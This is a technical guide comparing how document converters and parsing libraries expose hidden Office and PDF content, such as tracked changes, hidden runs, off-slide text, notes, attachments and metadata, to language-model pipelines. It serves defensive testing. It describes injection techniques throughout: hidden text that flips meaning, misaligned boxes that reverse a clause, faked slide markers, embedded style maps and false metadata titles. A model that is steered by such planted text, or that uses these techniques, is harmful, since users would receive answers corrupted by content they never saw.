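Some published instructions for coding agents use "all" as the normal way to read a Word file. In Guohongbin, in *Docx Cn*, a package of such instructions on the ClawHub site, the command for extracting text is:

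```
pandoc --track-changes=all document.docx -o output.md
```

An agent that follows this advice gets every pending change and every comment, including any that the user has never opened. The command writes Markdown, so the output keeps the labels. ClawHub's scanners flagged the package as suspicious, but mainly because its scripts compile and load native code. The scan also found Anthropic license terms in the package, so it may be a repost, and the same advice may be in use elsewhere.

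It makes sense for an agent that edits contracts to read everything, since it could otherwise overwrite a colleague's change. But if an agent only answers questions about a stranger's file, reading everything also exposes it to text hidden in comments and tracked deletions, which pandoc's default setting leaves out. Pandoc has no comparable setting for hidden runs.

### Mammoth

Mammoth, the library MarkItDown uses to convert Word files to HTML, has no setting for tracked changes. In *Add to python-mammoth a capability to output Tracked Changes from Word docx* (BogdanChernyachuk), a user explains that Mammoth skips w:del and keeps the contents of w:ins, which amounts to accepting every change. This gives the right answer for the tenant sentence. The user had asked for an option to show both deletions and insertions, because the output has no sign that anyone revised the text.

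Mammoth ignores comments by default, but a caller can include them with a *style map*, a list of rules that match parts of the Word file to HTML elements. The rule "comment-reference => sup" adds the comments at the end of the document and links each one to its place in the text. Because this keeps comments out of the sentences, they are easier to store separately than pandoc's inline comments.

Mammoth's style maps can match text by bold, italics, highlighting and several other kinds of formatting, but not by the hidden property. Since MarkItDown returns hidden runs, Mammoth evidently passes them on. A style-map rule can drop text that uses a particular named style. This helps with an organization's own templates but is unreliable for files from strangers, who can give a style any name.

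A Word file can contain its own style map, and Mammoth 1.9.0 combines it with the default rules unless the caller sets "includeEmbeddedStyleMap" to false. One documented rule drops every paragraph with a given style. The sender of a file could apparently use it to keep a visible warning out of the output, or use another rule to include comments that the pipeline meant to exclude. Pipelines that convert files from outside should turn the option off.

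### A filter for hidden runs

The basic rule is to drop a run if its hidden property is on, and to look at its styles if the run has no setting of its own. In python-docx, that takes two short functions:

```python
def style_hides(style):
    while style is not None:
        if style.font.hidden is not None:
            return style.font.hidden
        style = style.base_style
    return False

def split_hidden(paragraph):
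    shown, hidden = [], []
    for item in paragraph.iter_inner_content():
        for run in getattr(item, "runs", [item]):   # a link has its own runs
            flag = run.font.hidden
            if flag is None:                        # no setting on the run
                flag = style_hides(run.style) != style_hides(paragraph.style)
            (hidden if flag else shown).append(run.text)
    return "".join(shown), "".join(hidden)
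```

The outer loop uses iter_inner_content because paragraph.runs omits link text. Like the PDF filter, the function returns the hidden text instead of discarding it. It works on one paragraph, so the caller also has to run it on paragraphs in tables, headers and footers. The caller should resolve tracked changes before running it.

A filter that checked only font.hidden would miss text hidden by a style. An attacker could exploit this with one custom style, and Word would still hide the text. The function compares the paragraph and character styles with "!=" because the standard makes w:vanish a toggle, so text is visible when both styles turn it on. Table styles and the document's defaults can also hide text, but the function doesn't check them.

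The library has two related properties with confusing names, web_hidden and spec_vanish. The web_hidden property hides text only in Word's web view. docx4java's *webHidden (Web Hidden Text)* notes that it should not affect the normal page view, so a filter that dropped such text would leave out text that readers can see there. The spec_vanish property keeps text hidden even when the user asks Word to show hidden text. A stricter filter would count this text as hidden.

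White text passes this filter because it has no hidden property. A caller can read the color from font.color, but a style can also set the color, and colored backgrounds cause the same errors as in PDFs. Li's Prism tool removes white text only when the page background is also white. A filter should also check the shading of the paragraph and the table cell, and treat any match with the text color as a reason to look at the page.

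Tiny text needs a similar judgment. The font.size property gives the size if the run sets one, and a cutoff of two points would catch most attempts to hide a sentence this way. In one of Li's tests, half-point text got past both Prism's rules and a check that read text from a PDF version of the page. Only an image of the page would show that the text was too small to read.

### Slides and spreadsheets

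PowerPoint and Excel record most hidden content as simply as Word does, but python-pptx and openpyxl return much of it in the same lists as the visible content.

| Hidden content | How the file stores it | What the library returns | What a caller can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden slide | show="0" on the slide | Included in the list of slides | `slide._element.get("show")` |
| Speaker notes | A separate part for each slide | A separate notes object | `slide.has_notes_slide` |
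| Text off the slide | Coordinates outside the slide | Included in the slide's shapes | Shape position against slide size |
| Hidden sheet | A state in xl/workbook.xml | Included in the list of sheets | `sheet.sheet_state` |
| Hidden row | A property of the row | Included in the rows | `sheet.row_dimensions[7].hidden` |
| Hidden column | A property of a range of columns | Included in the rows | `sheet.column_dimensions["C"].hidden` |
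| Cell comment | A separate comments part | A separate field of the cell | `cell.comment` |

Speaker notes and cell comments are easy to keep out of the output because a script has to request them. A simple loop over cells or shapes, however, would return hidden rows and text placed off the slide. In Li's sample, 5% of spreadsheets had hidden rows, 5% of presentations had off-slide text, and about 1% of presentations had hidden slides.

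In openpyxl, a sheet's state can be "veryHidden" as well as "hidden", so code should test whether it equals "visible". If a file hides columns C to E as one block, openpyxl records the setting only under C, so a check on D returns False. The entry for C gives the whole range in its "min" and "max" values. In read-only mode, which pandas uses, openpyxl doesn't load row and column settings, so a table from pandas doesn't show which rows were hidden in Excel.

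A cell can also look empty when its row, column and sheet are all visible. The number format `;;;` displays nothing, whatever the cell contains, so a filter needs to check `cell.number_format` too. For a cell with a formula, openpyxl returns the formula unless the caller opens the file with `data_only=True`, in which case it returns the last saved result.

Excel hides rows when someone applies a filter, but an ordinary SUM still includes them. If the converter drops those rows, a model may wrongly report an error because the rows it receives don't add up to the total. For financial sheets, it is usually better to keep the hidden rows and add a column that marks them.

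### What to keep for which job

A contract reviewer needs the revisions, which show what the two sides are negotiating, and the comments, which often give the reasons. If "may not sublet" was changed to "may sublet with written consent", a model that receives only the accepted text can't identify the change. Pandoc's "all" setting with Markdown output suits this job. The pipeline should list hidden runs separately as warnings, since there is little legitimate reason for hidden text in a contract.

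The labels aren't proof, however. The author's name on a revision is ordinary text in the file, and the sample code in Vaquill's guide lets the developer set it to anything. A change made with tracking turned off leaves no revision. To find every change, the model also needs the previous version of the contract.

A public help desk has the opposite needs. A customer who asks about refunds should get the current policy, but a deleted paragraph could give them an old price, and an internal comment could reveal an employee's doubts about the product. Dropping comments, deletions and hidden runs protects both accuracy and confidential material.

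For a help desk, though, accepting the remaining insertions may publish a rule that nobody has approved, while rejecting all changes may bring back a rule that everyone agreed to remove months ago. The converter can't determine which of these applies. Because the organization owns these files, it can refuse to index any document that still has w:ins or w:del elements and send it back to its owner to accept or reject the changes in Word.

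## Markdown converters: what they write out from Office files

MarkItDown, Docling and Unstructured can each read Word, PowerPoint and Excel files with one function call and format the result for a language model. They call the parsing libraries and apply their own rules for what to keep, how to order it and whether to record where each piece of text came from.

### Markdown and labeled elements

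Markdown shows a model the document's structure for a few extra tokens and lets a pipeline split the text at headings rather than mid-topic. MarkItDown's documentation, hosted by Mintlify, recommends the output for text analysis, not for faithful copies that people will read. *Python MarkItDown*, by Pozo Ramos, describes connecting the converter to Claude Desktop so a chat user can convert files on demand.

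Unstructured returns a list of elements, each a piece of text with a category such as Title, NarrativeText or ListItem. According to Unstructured's *Partitioning*, the categories let users choose what to keep. Someone training a summarization model, for example, might want only the narrative text. Docling builds an internal document object and exports it as JSON, HTML or Markdown, according to *Advanced Layout Analysis Models for Docling* (2025).

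Unstructured assigns each piece of text a category based on the role it seems to play, and the category can be wrong. LangChain OpenTutorial's *Converting PPTX to Langchain Documents Using Unstructured* runs the converter on a set of lecture slides. The first three elements are the course's title, its number and the lecturer's name, all categorized as Title. The category also doesn't show whether the text was visible, so a false claim in a box beyond the slide's edge could be categorized as Title too.

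### What the converters inherit

Analytics Vidhya's *8 Things To Do With Microsoft’s MarkItDown Library* lists the libraries behind MarkItDown. Docling and Unstructured use mostly the same ones:

| Converter | Word | PowerPoint | Excel |
|---|---|---|---|
| MarkItDown | Mammoth | python-pptx | pandas, which calls openpyxl |
| Docling | python-docx | python-pptx | openpyxl |
| Unstructured | python-docx | python-pptx | pandas, which calls openpyxl |

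A converter omits any text its library doesn't read, unless its developers write extra code to extract it. MarkItDown drops Word footers because Mammoth, the library it uses to read Word files, drops them. MarkItDown also appears to leave on Mammoth's support for style maps embedded in the file, so the file's sender could influence which paragraphs it keeps.

A program has to request speaker notes separately, as python-pptx's *Working with Notes Slides* shows, so if a converter returns notes, its developers chose to include them. But converters include hidden slides unless developers add a check to exclude them.

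### Ten converters and 31 locations

In the marker tests, Li ran all ten converters at their default settings. Of the 31 locations with a gap, 19 were injections (10 in PowerPoint, 4 in Word and 5 in Excel) and 12 were omissions (1 in PowerPoint, 8 in Word and 3 in Excel).

Each cell below gives injections first and omissions second. Calamine is an Excel reader written in Rust.

| Converter | PowerPoint | Word | Excel |
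|---|---|---|---|
| MarkItDown | 9 / 1 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| Docling | 4 / 1 | 1 / 4 | 1 / 2 |
| Unstructured | 5 / 1 | 1 / 6 | 3 / 3 |
| Apache Tika | 8 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 4 / 0 |
| python-pptx | 7 / 1 | – | – |
| python-docx | – | 1 / 6 | – |
| docx2python | – | 2 / 4 | – |
| openpyxl | – | – | 4 / 3 |
| pandas | – | – | 3 / 3 |
| calamine | – | – | 3 / 3 |

The main problem with PowerPoint files is hidden text. MarkItDown returns it from nine locations, including off-slide boxes, hidden slides, speaker notes, image descriptions, shape names and slide masters (the templates behind the slides). The only visible text that converters missed was in a shape stored in two versions, one for current programs and a fallback for older ones. Office shows the current version, but only Tika returned it.

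With Word files, the converters mostly lose visible text. python-docx and Unstructured each missed text in six visible parts of the document, including headers, footers, footnotes, text boxes and content controls (the fill-in fields in forms).

Excel converters expose hidden sheets, hidden rows and defined names, which are labels that an author gives to cells. Several also drop visible text such as sheet names, chart text and printed headers. A missing sheet name can change a language model's answer if only the sheet names, such as "2025 actual" and "2026 forecast", distinguish two similar tables.

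By these counts, Docling is a better choice than Unstructured for files from strangers, since it had no more gaps of either kind in any format and fewer in most. Docling and MarkItDown are closer for Word, where MarkItDown kept one more visible location but exposed one more hidden one. For PowerPoint, Docling exposed less than half as many hidden locations as MarkItDown. The counts weight all locations equally, but a leaked shape name usually does less harm than a lost footer. Liu and colleagues also found more hidden Word text in Docling's output than Li did, so a team should run its own marker file before relying on the difference.

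### One slide through two converters

An example slide has the title "Northern region" and a text box that reads "Sales rose 4%." A picture below them has the description "Bar chart of monthly sales". Another text box, level with the first but past the slide's right edge, reads "The audit found no problems." The speaker notes read "Two large orders may fall through."

MarkItDown's output should look roughly like this:

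```
<!-- Slide number: 1 -->
# Northern region
Sales rose 4%.
The audit found no problems.

![Bar chart of monthly sales](Picture3.jpg)

### Notes:
Two large orders may fall through.
```

Docling's default Markdown should be shorter:

```
# Northern region

Sales rose 4%.

The audit found no problems.

<!-- image -->
```

MarkItDown labels the note with a heading and puts the image description inside image markup. Docling omits both the note and the description. Both converters output the text of the off-slide box without a label, so nothing in the text a model receives marks the audit claim as different from the sales figure.

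Some converters remove even the labels that MarkItDown keeps. According to its source code, office_oxide, a small Rust library, adds speaker notes to the end of a slide as ordinary paragraphs. Its plain-text code also puts image descriptions in the same list as the text of visible boxes. With this converter, the warning about the two orders would follow the slide's text as one more sentence.

Labels in Markdown are also easy to lose or fake. If a chunk boundary falls inside a long note, the second chunk won't have the "Notes" heading. A note can include a line that looks like the comment MarkItDown writes at the start of a slide, followed by a false title. This would look like a new slide in the output, because Markdown doesn't separate the converter's own marks from text copied from the file.

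A label in an element's metadata or a JSON field is harder to fake, because the converter stores it apart from the text. The pipeline should keep that label through chunking and add it to the model's input as late as possible. Converting everything to one Markdown string at the start discards information that a later filter could have used.

Text written by a model can lose its label too. In Docling's published schema, a picture description can include a confidence score and the name of the program that created it. The Markdown export doesn't mark these descriptions unless the caller sets "mark_meta" to true. MarkItDown can also use a model to describe a picture, and it puts that description in the same brackets as the one from the file. A reader of the Markdown can't tell whether the slide's author or a model wrote it.

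### Docling's content layers

Docling has the most useful option of the three for filtering content by visibility. It assigns every item to one of five *content layers*: body, furniture (repeated page material such as headers and footers), background, invisible or notes. The export functions write out only the body by default, and their `included_content_layers` argument sets which layers to include.

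For equipment manuals, a caller can add the furniture layer, which should bring back headers and footers:

```python
from docling.document_converter import DocumentConverter
from docling_core.types.doc.document import ContentLayer

doc = DocumentConverter().convert("manual.docx").document
text = doc.export_to_markdown(
    included_content_layers={ContentLayer.BODY, ContentLayer.FURNITURE}
)
```

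The effect of this setting on slides depends on the version. Docling first read speaker notes in version 2.28.0 and moved them to their own layer in version 2.91.0. Between those versions, notes were in the furniture layer, so a caller who requested footers could also get notes. A PowerPoint guide on Mintlify still describes notes as furniture, but its sample loop doesn't request the furniture layer, so it probably finds no notes.

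Docling's layers don't reliably separate visible text from hidden text. Its Excel reader puts hidden sheets in the invisible layer, which may help explain its single Excel injection. But Docling still exposed four hidden locations in PowerPoint, so callers can't assume that the body layer contains only visible text. The layers can also remove visible text. One user on Good First Issue, a site that lists open GitHub issues, reported that Docling treats everything before the first heading of a web page as furniture. That text then disappears from the Markdown and from the chunks a pipeline indexes.

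Docling has no PowerPoint setting for off-slide boxes, but the Mintlify guide explains that it keeps each item's position and the size of the slide. A short function can compare them:

```python
def is_off_slide(item, doc):
    if not item.prov:                  # no position recorded
        return False
    place = item.prov[0]
    box, size = place.bbox, doc.pages[place.page_no].size
    return (box.r <= 0 or box.l >= size.width
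            or max(box.t, box.b) <= 0
            or min(box.t, box.b) >= size.height)

doc = DocumentConverter().convert("deck.pptx").document
for item, _ in doc.iterate_items(included_content_layers=set(ContentLayer)):
    if getattr(item, "text", ""):
        print(item.content_layer.value, is_off_slide(item, doc), item.text)
```

The loop prints each string with its layer and flags off-slide text. For the sample slide, it should flag the audit claim and give the note its own layer. It skips tables, which store their text in cells. Boxes inside a group may use the group's coordinates, so the function can misjudge their position.

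It is less clear whether Docling reads comments. In a request on Good First Issue, a user reported that it ignores them in all three Office formats, but the current schema has a comments field on every item, so newer versions may read at least some comments. Small fixes also change the output. According to the release notes, version 2.121.0 fixed how Docling reads Word content controls that also hold a picture.

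### Settings in Unstructured and MarkItDown

Unstructured's documentation lists page breaks as the only option for Word and PowerPoint files, and no options for Excel. The library's PowerPoint function also accepts an "include_slide_notes" argument, which the list leaves out. Callers should set it explicitly instead of relying on the default, then test it by putting a marker in the notes and checking whether it appears in the output.

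Text placed outside the slide needs its own test, with a marker past each of the four edges, because a check for negative coordinates catches only text boxes to the left of the slide or above it. An old code change, Unstructured's *Rfctr*, mentions off-slide detection as something to refine later.

For Word files, Unstructured's documentation describes Header elements at the start of each section and Footer elements at the end, with a field that shows whether they apply to the first page, even pages or the rest. Li, however, found that Unstructured dropped both. The cause could be the version, the test file or the way Li called the library. If headers come through, their labels make them easy to separate from the body. A team that needs them can look for a marker in the output before relying on either the documentation or Li's results.

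MarkItDown has no option for controlling speaker notes, hidden slides, hidden rows or hidden Word text. A caller can pass it a Mammoth style map, but that doesn't help with hidden runs. The security warning at the top of its README, which Gitpedia's *MarkItDown* reproduces, is about access rather than hidden content. The converter can open anything the surrounding program can open, so the developers advise callers to restrict its inputs.

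The best way to control MarkItDown's output is therefore to edit the file before converting it. A script can make a copy, use python-pptx to clear its notes and remove its hidden slides and off-slide boxes, and then convert it. Deleting the "Notes" sections from the Markdown is less reliable because a note with a fake slide marker could survive.

### Why a detector can't just flag these features

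Li's sample of 2,229 real files shows how common the same features are in ordinary documents. Li counted a feature only if it contained text or changed a displayed value.

| Format | Hidden text that converters may emit | Visible content that they may drop or change |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint (312 files) | Speaker notes 71%, off-slide text 5%, hidden slides 1% | Not measured |
| Word (1,000 files) | Hidden text 7% | Footers 56%, headers 24%, footnotes 13%, text boxes 12% |
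| Excel (917 files) | Hidden sheets 6%, comments 5%, hidden rows 5% | Number formats that alter the value 7% |

An attacker's file can use the same notes, footers and number formats as an ordinary one, so its structure doesn't stand out. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 presentations have a false claim in their notes, and the rest have notes as often as the files in Li's sample. A rule that flagged every presentation with notes would catch all 10, along with about 700 harmless ones.

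Flagging works better for rarer features. At the same attack rate, a rule for hidden Word text would flag about 70 harmless files per 1,000, which a person could plausibly review, and a rule for hidden slides would flag about 13. These rates come largely from government files and could be quite different for résumés or sales decks, so an organization should measure its own rates before setting a rule.

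To find out whether the hidden text matters, someone has to compare what the model receives with what a reader sees, because flags of this kind can't show that. A note is harmless if it repeats the slide but could change an answer if it contradicts it.

### Visible text in the wrong order

Converters can also change the meaning of visible text. Li's four-box test slide had A and B in the top row and C and D below, with each right-hand box slightly higher than the box to its left.

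| Converter | Order in the output | Apparent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Docling | A B C D | Row by row, as a person reads |
| MarkItDown and Unstructured | B A D C | Exact height, then distance from the left |
| python-pptx and Tika | C A D B | Order in the file |

Sorting boxes by exact height can put text in the wrong order, because people place boxes by hand and rarely line them up perfectly. On a slide that compares two products, a small misalignment could put a price before the wrong name. An attacker can also misalign boxes on purpose. In the "Contractor indemnifies Client" slide, Li raised each box by one coordinate unit relative to the box on its left. PowerPoint has 914,400 units to the inch, so nobody could see the difference, but it was enough to reverse the clause in a strict sort. Li also listed the boxes in reverse in the file, so converters that follow file order also reverse the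 clause.

Grouping boxes into rows before sorting them fixes both cases, and Docling's result is consistent with that approach. But the method needs a limit on how far apart two boxes in the same row can be, and an attacker can exceed it. In Li's tests of Prism, shifting a box by about seven points was enough to defeat a simple grouping rule.

Converters can also lose or misplace text in Word's floating text boxes. In Li's example, a text box adds "not" to the sentence "the contract is valid". MarkItDown and python-docx leave out the box, while Docling puts "not" after the paragraph, where it no longer clearly applies to anything.

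### Stored numbers and joined words

MarkItDown, Docling and Unstructured all returned the stored number in Li's test of a scaled Excel cell, so switching between them won't fix this problem.

Stored values keep digits that Excel rounds off for display, so they are better for calculations. But the output no longer includes the number format, which tells a reader how to interpret them. This is usually harmless when 7% comes out as 0.07, but not when the format scales the number by a thousand. For financial sheets, a pipeline can use openpyxl to write each cell's number format next to its value, or at least flag formats that scale the number.

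Word converters also join neighboring runs without a space, and all six that Li tested turned a hidden "un" and a visible "authorized" into "unauthorized". Omitting the space is normally correct, because Word often splits a word into several runs during editing and a space between them would break many ordinary words. The error comes from including the hidden "un", so a filter has to remove hidden runs before the converter joins the text. With MarkItDown, that again means editing a copy of the file before conversion.

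## Apache Tika: embedded files, attachments and metadata

Apache Tika is a Java toolkit that detects a file's type and extracts its text and metadata. It also opens files stored inside other files, with no default limit on how deeply they are nested. A claim in a spreadsheet attached to a contract can therefore reach a model even if it doesn't appear in the contract itself.

### Detection, parsing and output

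Tika first identifies a file's type from its contents and name. Word and Excel files are both ZIP archives, so Tika has to look inside the archive to tell them apart. Tika then runs the parser for the file's format. Most of its parsers wrap another library, such as PDFBox for PDFs and Apache POI for Office files. The parser outputs text and a set of named metadata fields.

If Tika misidentifies a file's type, it uses the wrong parser. According to Apache Tika's *Release 4.0.0* (2026), earlier versions misidentified some PDFs as MATLAB source code when the files began with a print-job ticket.

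Tika is common in search systems. Its plug-ins can send results to Solr, OpenSearch or Elasticsearch, and CoreMedia's *Configuring Tika ParseContext* describes how a content-management system's search engine uses it. LangChain4j, a Java framework for language-model applications, also has a Tika loader. The loader can attach the metadata to the document, according to its *Class ApacheTikaDocumentParser* page.

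Tika 4 came out on August 18, 2026, and changed the default output from XHTML to Markdown. The project still supports version 3, so a pipeline may be running either. Several of the defaults below differ between the two versions.

### How Tika opens files inside files

Tika handles a file with attachments as follows:

1. It detects the type of the outer file, or container, and starts the matching parser.
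2. When that parser finds an embedded file, it passes the file to a component called the embedded document extractor.
3. The extractor checks the limits on depth and number, along with any rule the developer has added about which files to open.
4. Tika detects the embedded file's type and runs the parser for it. If that parser finds more files, the process repeats from step 2.
5. Tika either adds the embedded file's text to the container's text or puts it in a separate record.

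The separate records form a list. According to Adobe's *Class RecursiveParserWrapper*, a copy of Tika's documentation, the container's record comes first, and each record can hold its file's text in a content field.

OneOffTech notes that PDF parsers generally don't read attachments unless the developer asks for them. Tika normally does, but Apache Tika's *Migrating to Tika 4.x* warns about code that runs the PDF parser directly with an empty configuration object. In that case, version 3 still opened the attachments, but version 4 skips them without an error. An upgrade can therefore remove attachments from an index, and nothing in the output will show that they are missing.

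### A spreadsheet inside a Word file inside a PDF

Suppose a supplier sends a file, offer.pdf. Its only page reads "We can deliver 40 pumps by March." The PDF has an attachment, terms.docx, which contains the sentence "Payment is due in 30 days." The Word file has an embedded spreadsheet, costs.xlsx, with a cell that reads "Prices rise 12% in January." Someone who opens the PDF sees the page and perhaps the attachment's name in a side panel.

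Tika can run as a server, with a different address for each kind of output. The plain-text address, /tika/text, should return something like this:

```
We can deliver 40 pumps by March.

terms.docx
Payment is due in 30 days.

costs.xlsx
Sheet1
Prices rise 12% in January.
```

Only the file names separate the three documents, and the sender chose those names. A sender who names an attachment "Approved by legal.docx" could add that phrase to the text.

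The recursive address, /rmeta/text, returns a list. With most of the fields removed, it would look like this:

```json
[
  {"tk:resource-name": "offer.pdf",
   "Content-Type": "application/pdf",
   "tk:content": "We can deliver 40 pumps by March."},
  {"tk:resource-name": "terms.docx",
   "tk:embedded-depth": "1",
   "tk:embedded-resource-path": "/terms.docx",
   "tk:content": "Payment is due in 30 days."},
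  {"tk:resource-name": "costs.xlsx",
   "tk:embedded-depth": "2",
   "tk:embedded-resource-path": "/terms.docx/costs.xlsx",
   "tk:content": "Sheet1 Prices rise 12% in January."}
]
```

The embedded records may come in another order, so code should use the path to work out which file contained which. The other server outputs, which Apache Tika's *Migrating Tika Server to 4.x* describes, treat the spreadsheet's sentence differently:

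| Output | What it returns | Where the sentence about prices goes |
|---|---|---|
| /tika | One Markdown text | Near the end |
| /tika/text | One plain text | Near the end |
| /tika/json | One record with metadata and text | In the merged text |
| /rmeta | A list with one record per file | In the record for costs.xlsx |
| /meta | The container's metadata | Nowhere |

If a pipeline indexes the merged text, all three sentences fit in one chunk. A user who asks about price rises will get the 12% figure with a citation to offer.pdf, although it doesn't appear on the page. With /rmeta, the pipeline can cite the spreadsheet by its path or leave out every embedded record. It can also keep only the kinds of attachment it needs, such as the XML data in an electronic invoice. That data still needs checking, because the total in the XML may not match the total on the page.

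The /tika/xml endpoint is a reasonable compromise for a pipeline that needs a single text. According to the change log for version 2.3.0, Tika wraps embedded files in "package-entry" elements, which code can look for in XHTML output but not in plain text.

### Limits on embedded files

Apache Tika's *Setting Limits* lists these defaults:

| Limit | Default | What happens when a file reaches it |
|---|---|---|
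| Depth of embedded files | None | Tika skips deeper files and sets a warning field |
| Number of embedded files | None | Tika stops and sets a warning field |
| Characters of extracted text | None | Tika cuts the text off and sets a warning field |
| Archives within archives | 10 levels | Tika raises an error |
| Total processing time | 1 hour | Tika skips the remaining embedded files and reports a partial timeout |

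With a depth limit of 1, Tika would read terms.docx but not costs.xlsx. A limit of 0 should leave only the PDF itself.

Each limit prevents some injections but may also omit legitimate content. According to Apache Tika's *Class OutputLimits*, the character limit applies to the container and its embedded files together, so a long report can use up the limit before Tika reaches an attached appendix. The warning fields are in the metadata, so a pipeline that requests only plain text won't receive them.

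Upgrading the server from version 3 to version 4 can also remove a limit on embedded files. Version 3 let a client cap their number with a request header called maxEmbeddedResources. Version 4 ignores that header without an error, so the same client will start receiving every attachment. The limit now belongs in the "parse-context" section of the server's configuration file. Tika rejects unknown settings in most places but, according to Apache Tika's *Configuration*, not inside some components of that section, so a misspelled limit could go unnoticed. A nested test file with a marker string at each level will show whether the limit works.

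A fixed depth is crude because it treats an invoice's data file and an unexpected spreadsheet alike. Developers who call Tika from Java can supply a document selector, which is code that decides whether to extract each embedded file's text. CoreMedia gives attachments in PDFs as an example of such files.

### Settings for PDFs

PDFBox's own text extractor leaves out annotations and form values, but Tika adds both. Apache Tika's *PDFParser Configuration* gives the defaults for version 4:

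| Setting | What it adds | Default |
|---|---|---|
| extractAnnotationText | Comments and form-field captions | On |
| extractBookmarksText | Titles from the bookmarks panel | On |
| extractAcroFormContent | Form-field content | On |
| extractMarkedContent | Text with its structure tags | Off |
| extractActions | JavaScript, as embedded files | Off |
| extractIncrementalUpdateInfo | A count of earlier saved versions | On |
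| parseIncrementalUpdates | The text of earlier saved versions | Off |

None of these settings removes white, transparent or covered text, which Tika receives from PDFBox.

Most pipelines should leave form data extraction on. According to Apache Tika's *Package org.apache.tika.parser.pdf*, the content of form fields comes at the end of the document, so chunking may separate an answer from its printed question. Marked-content extraction is listed on the same page as an "alpha" feature, at least when it first appeared. Testers should check that it doesn't lose footers, which are outside the structure tree.

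Comments and bookmarks are easier to do without. A reader may never open the comment or the bookmarks panel, and the author can type anything in either. The following configuration turns both off and ignores attachments:

```json
{
  "parsers": [
    {"pdf-parser": {
      "extractAnnotationText": false,
      "extractBookmarksText": false
    }},
    {"default-parser": {}}
  ],
  "parse-context": {
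    "embedded-limits": {"maxDepth": 0}
  }
}
```

The "default-parser" line keeps Tika's other parsers. Without it, Tika would read only PDFs.

Tika's OCR setting can also affect which text a model receives. In the default "AUTO" mode, with an OCR engine installed, Tika runs OCR only on pages with fewer than 10 characters of text. A scan with an invisible text layer has far more than that, so Tika returns the layer without comparing it to the image. The "OCR_ONLY" mode reads the image instead, which is safer for scans from unknown sources.

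Some PDFs contain an XFA form, which is stored as XML. Tika tries to process this form before the ordinary form fields, according to *Class PDFParserConfig*. In 2025, Apache disclosed an XML external entity flaw in this code, CVE-2025-54988. An external entity is a reference to a file or address outside the document, and an unsafe parser opens it and may insert its contents. A PDF with a crafted XFA form could make Tika read files on its own server or send requests to internal systems. This is worse than an ordinary injection because the inserted text could come from outside the uploaded file. Apache fixed the flaw in version 3.2.2 on August 6, 2025, so anyone running an older version should upgrade.

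### Earlier versions saved inside a PDF

A program can save changes to a PDF as an *incremental update*, which adds new objects at the end of the file and leaves the old ones in place. If a supplier changes a price from $9,000 to $7,000 this way, a viewer uses the newest objects and displays $7,000, but the page with $9,000 is still in the file. A program that reads only as far as the end of the first version will recover the old price.

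By default, Tika extracts a PDF's current text and reports the number of incremental updates in the field pdf:incremental-update-count. Version 3 reported the count only if the caller asked for it. Filling in or signing a form can create an update, so an update is not suspicious in itself.

If the caller turns on parseIncrementalUpdates, Tika treats up to 10 earlier versions of a PDF as embedded files. If the price in a contract changed between versions, merged output would give a model both prices, and it might quote the old one. With /rmeta, each version should have its own record, and Tika has a field for the version number. The setting is useful for investigating how a contract changed, but it should be off in a system that answers customers' questions.

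### Settings for Office files

Apache Tika's *Class OfficeParserConfig* describes the equivalent settings for Word, PowerPoint and Excel. For three of them, it gives no default:

| Setting | What it adds | Default |
|---|---|---|
| includeDeletedContent | Tracked deletions in Word | Not stated |
| includeMoveFromContent | Moved Word text in its old position | Off |
| includeHeadersAndFooters | Headers and footers | Not stated |
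| includeSlideNotes | Speaker notes | On |
| includeSlideMasterContent | Text from slide, notes and handout masters | Not stated |
| includeShapeBasedContent | Text in Word and Excel shapes | On |
| includeGlossary | Stored building blocks in Word files | On |

Callers should set the first, third and fifth of these explicitly. The deletion setting works only in Tika's streaming Word parser. Version 4 removed the other parser that version 3 had, so the setting should now apply to every DOCX file.

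Word stores text moved with tracked changes at both its old and new positions, so it can appear twice. By default, Tika returns only the text at the new position, as it would appear with the changes accepted.

The glossary, a less familiar source of hidden text, holds reusable passages and placeholder text for form fields, none of which has to appear in the document. An organization's template might store an old warranty clause there, and by default Tika would include that clause in the text it extracts from every file made from the template. Turning off glossary extraction should rarely remove anything a reader can see.

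### More visible text, and more hidden text

In Li's marker tests, Tika missed one of the 12 visible locations, in Word, and had the fewest omissions of any converter in every format. But it exposed 15 of the 19 hidden locations, between three and eight in each format. MarkItDown exposed 14 hidden locations and missed six visible ones, so switching to it from Tika would lose more of the document and barely reduce the hidden text. Docling exposed six hidden locations and missed seven visible ones, which makes it the better alternative to Tika for files from strangers.

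Tika suits collections that an organization wrote itself, such as equipment manuals with limits in the footers, or financial spreadsheets with scaled numbers.

Turning off notes and masters should reduce the PowerPoint count. But Tika has no Office setting for hidden slides, off-slide text, hidden rows or hidden Word text. As with MarkItDown, a pipeline has to remove these from a copy of the file before conversion.

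The results may also depend on the Tika version. When a file stores a shape in two forms, version 4 reads the current form by default, while older versions read the fallback. Version 3 may therefore miss the PowerPoint shape that only Tika returned in Li's test.

### Metadata that the author controls

Tika returns the file's own claims about itself alongside fields that Tika works out. Apache Tika's *Metadata Changes in Tika 4.x* separates them by prefix:

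| Field | Source | Can the file's author choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| dc:title, dc:creator | Document properties | Yes |
| pdf:docinfo:producer | PDF properties | Yes |
| office: plus a name | Custom Office properties | Yes, including the name |
| html: plus a name | Tags in a web page | Yes, including the name |
| extended-properties:HiddenSlides | A count saved in the Office file | Yes, by editing the file |
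| tk:parsed-by | Tika's record of the parser | No |
| tk:content | Extracted text | Yes, because it is the document's text |

A file can't add its own field with the "tk:" prefix, but the prefix doesn't make a field's value trustworthy. The file still supplies all of the text in tk:content and the attachment names in tk:resource-name. Version 3 didn't protect its field names, so a document with a custom property called "X-TIKA:Parsed-By" could overwrite Tika's own value.

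Metadata can hold a lot of text. Tika has an optional limiter with a default cap of 100 KB per field, or about 50,000 characters. The limiter can also keep only a listed set of fields, which is better protection than the size cap because most retrieval systems need only a few.

If an author types a false title, such as "Approved 2026 price list", in a file's properties, Tika returns it as dc:title. A metadata filter may rename the field before a plug-in writes the title to the search index, where it can affect ranking, appear in citations or become part of a model's prompt. The title can also appear in the extracted text. In version 4, /tika/text returns only the body, but /tika/json/text processes the whole document, so its output begins with the title as an unlabeled line.

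Metadata also has legitimate uses. OneOffTech suggests that an organization whose document system stamps an ID on each PDF can use it to check where a file came from. On its own, this check will catch mistakes but not a sender who copies an ID from a genuine file. OneOffTech also warns that the creator and producer fields may contain personal information, which is a reason to remove them before sending files to a cloud service.

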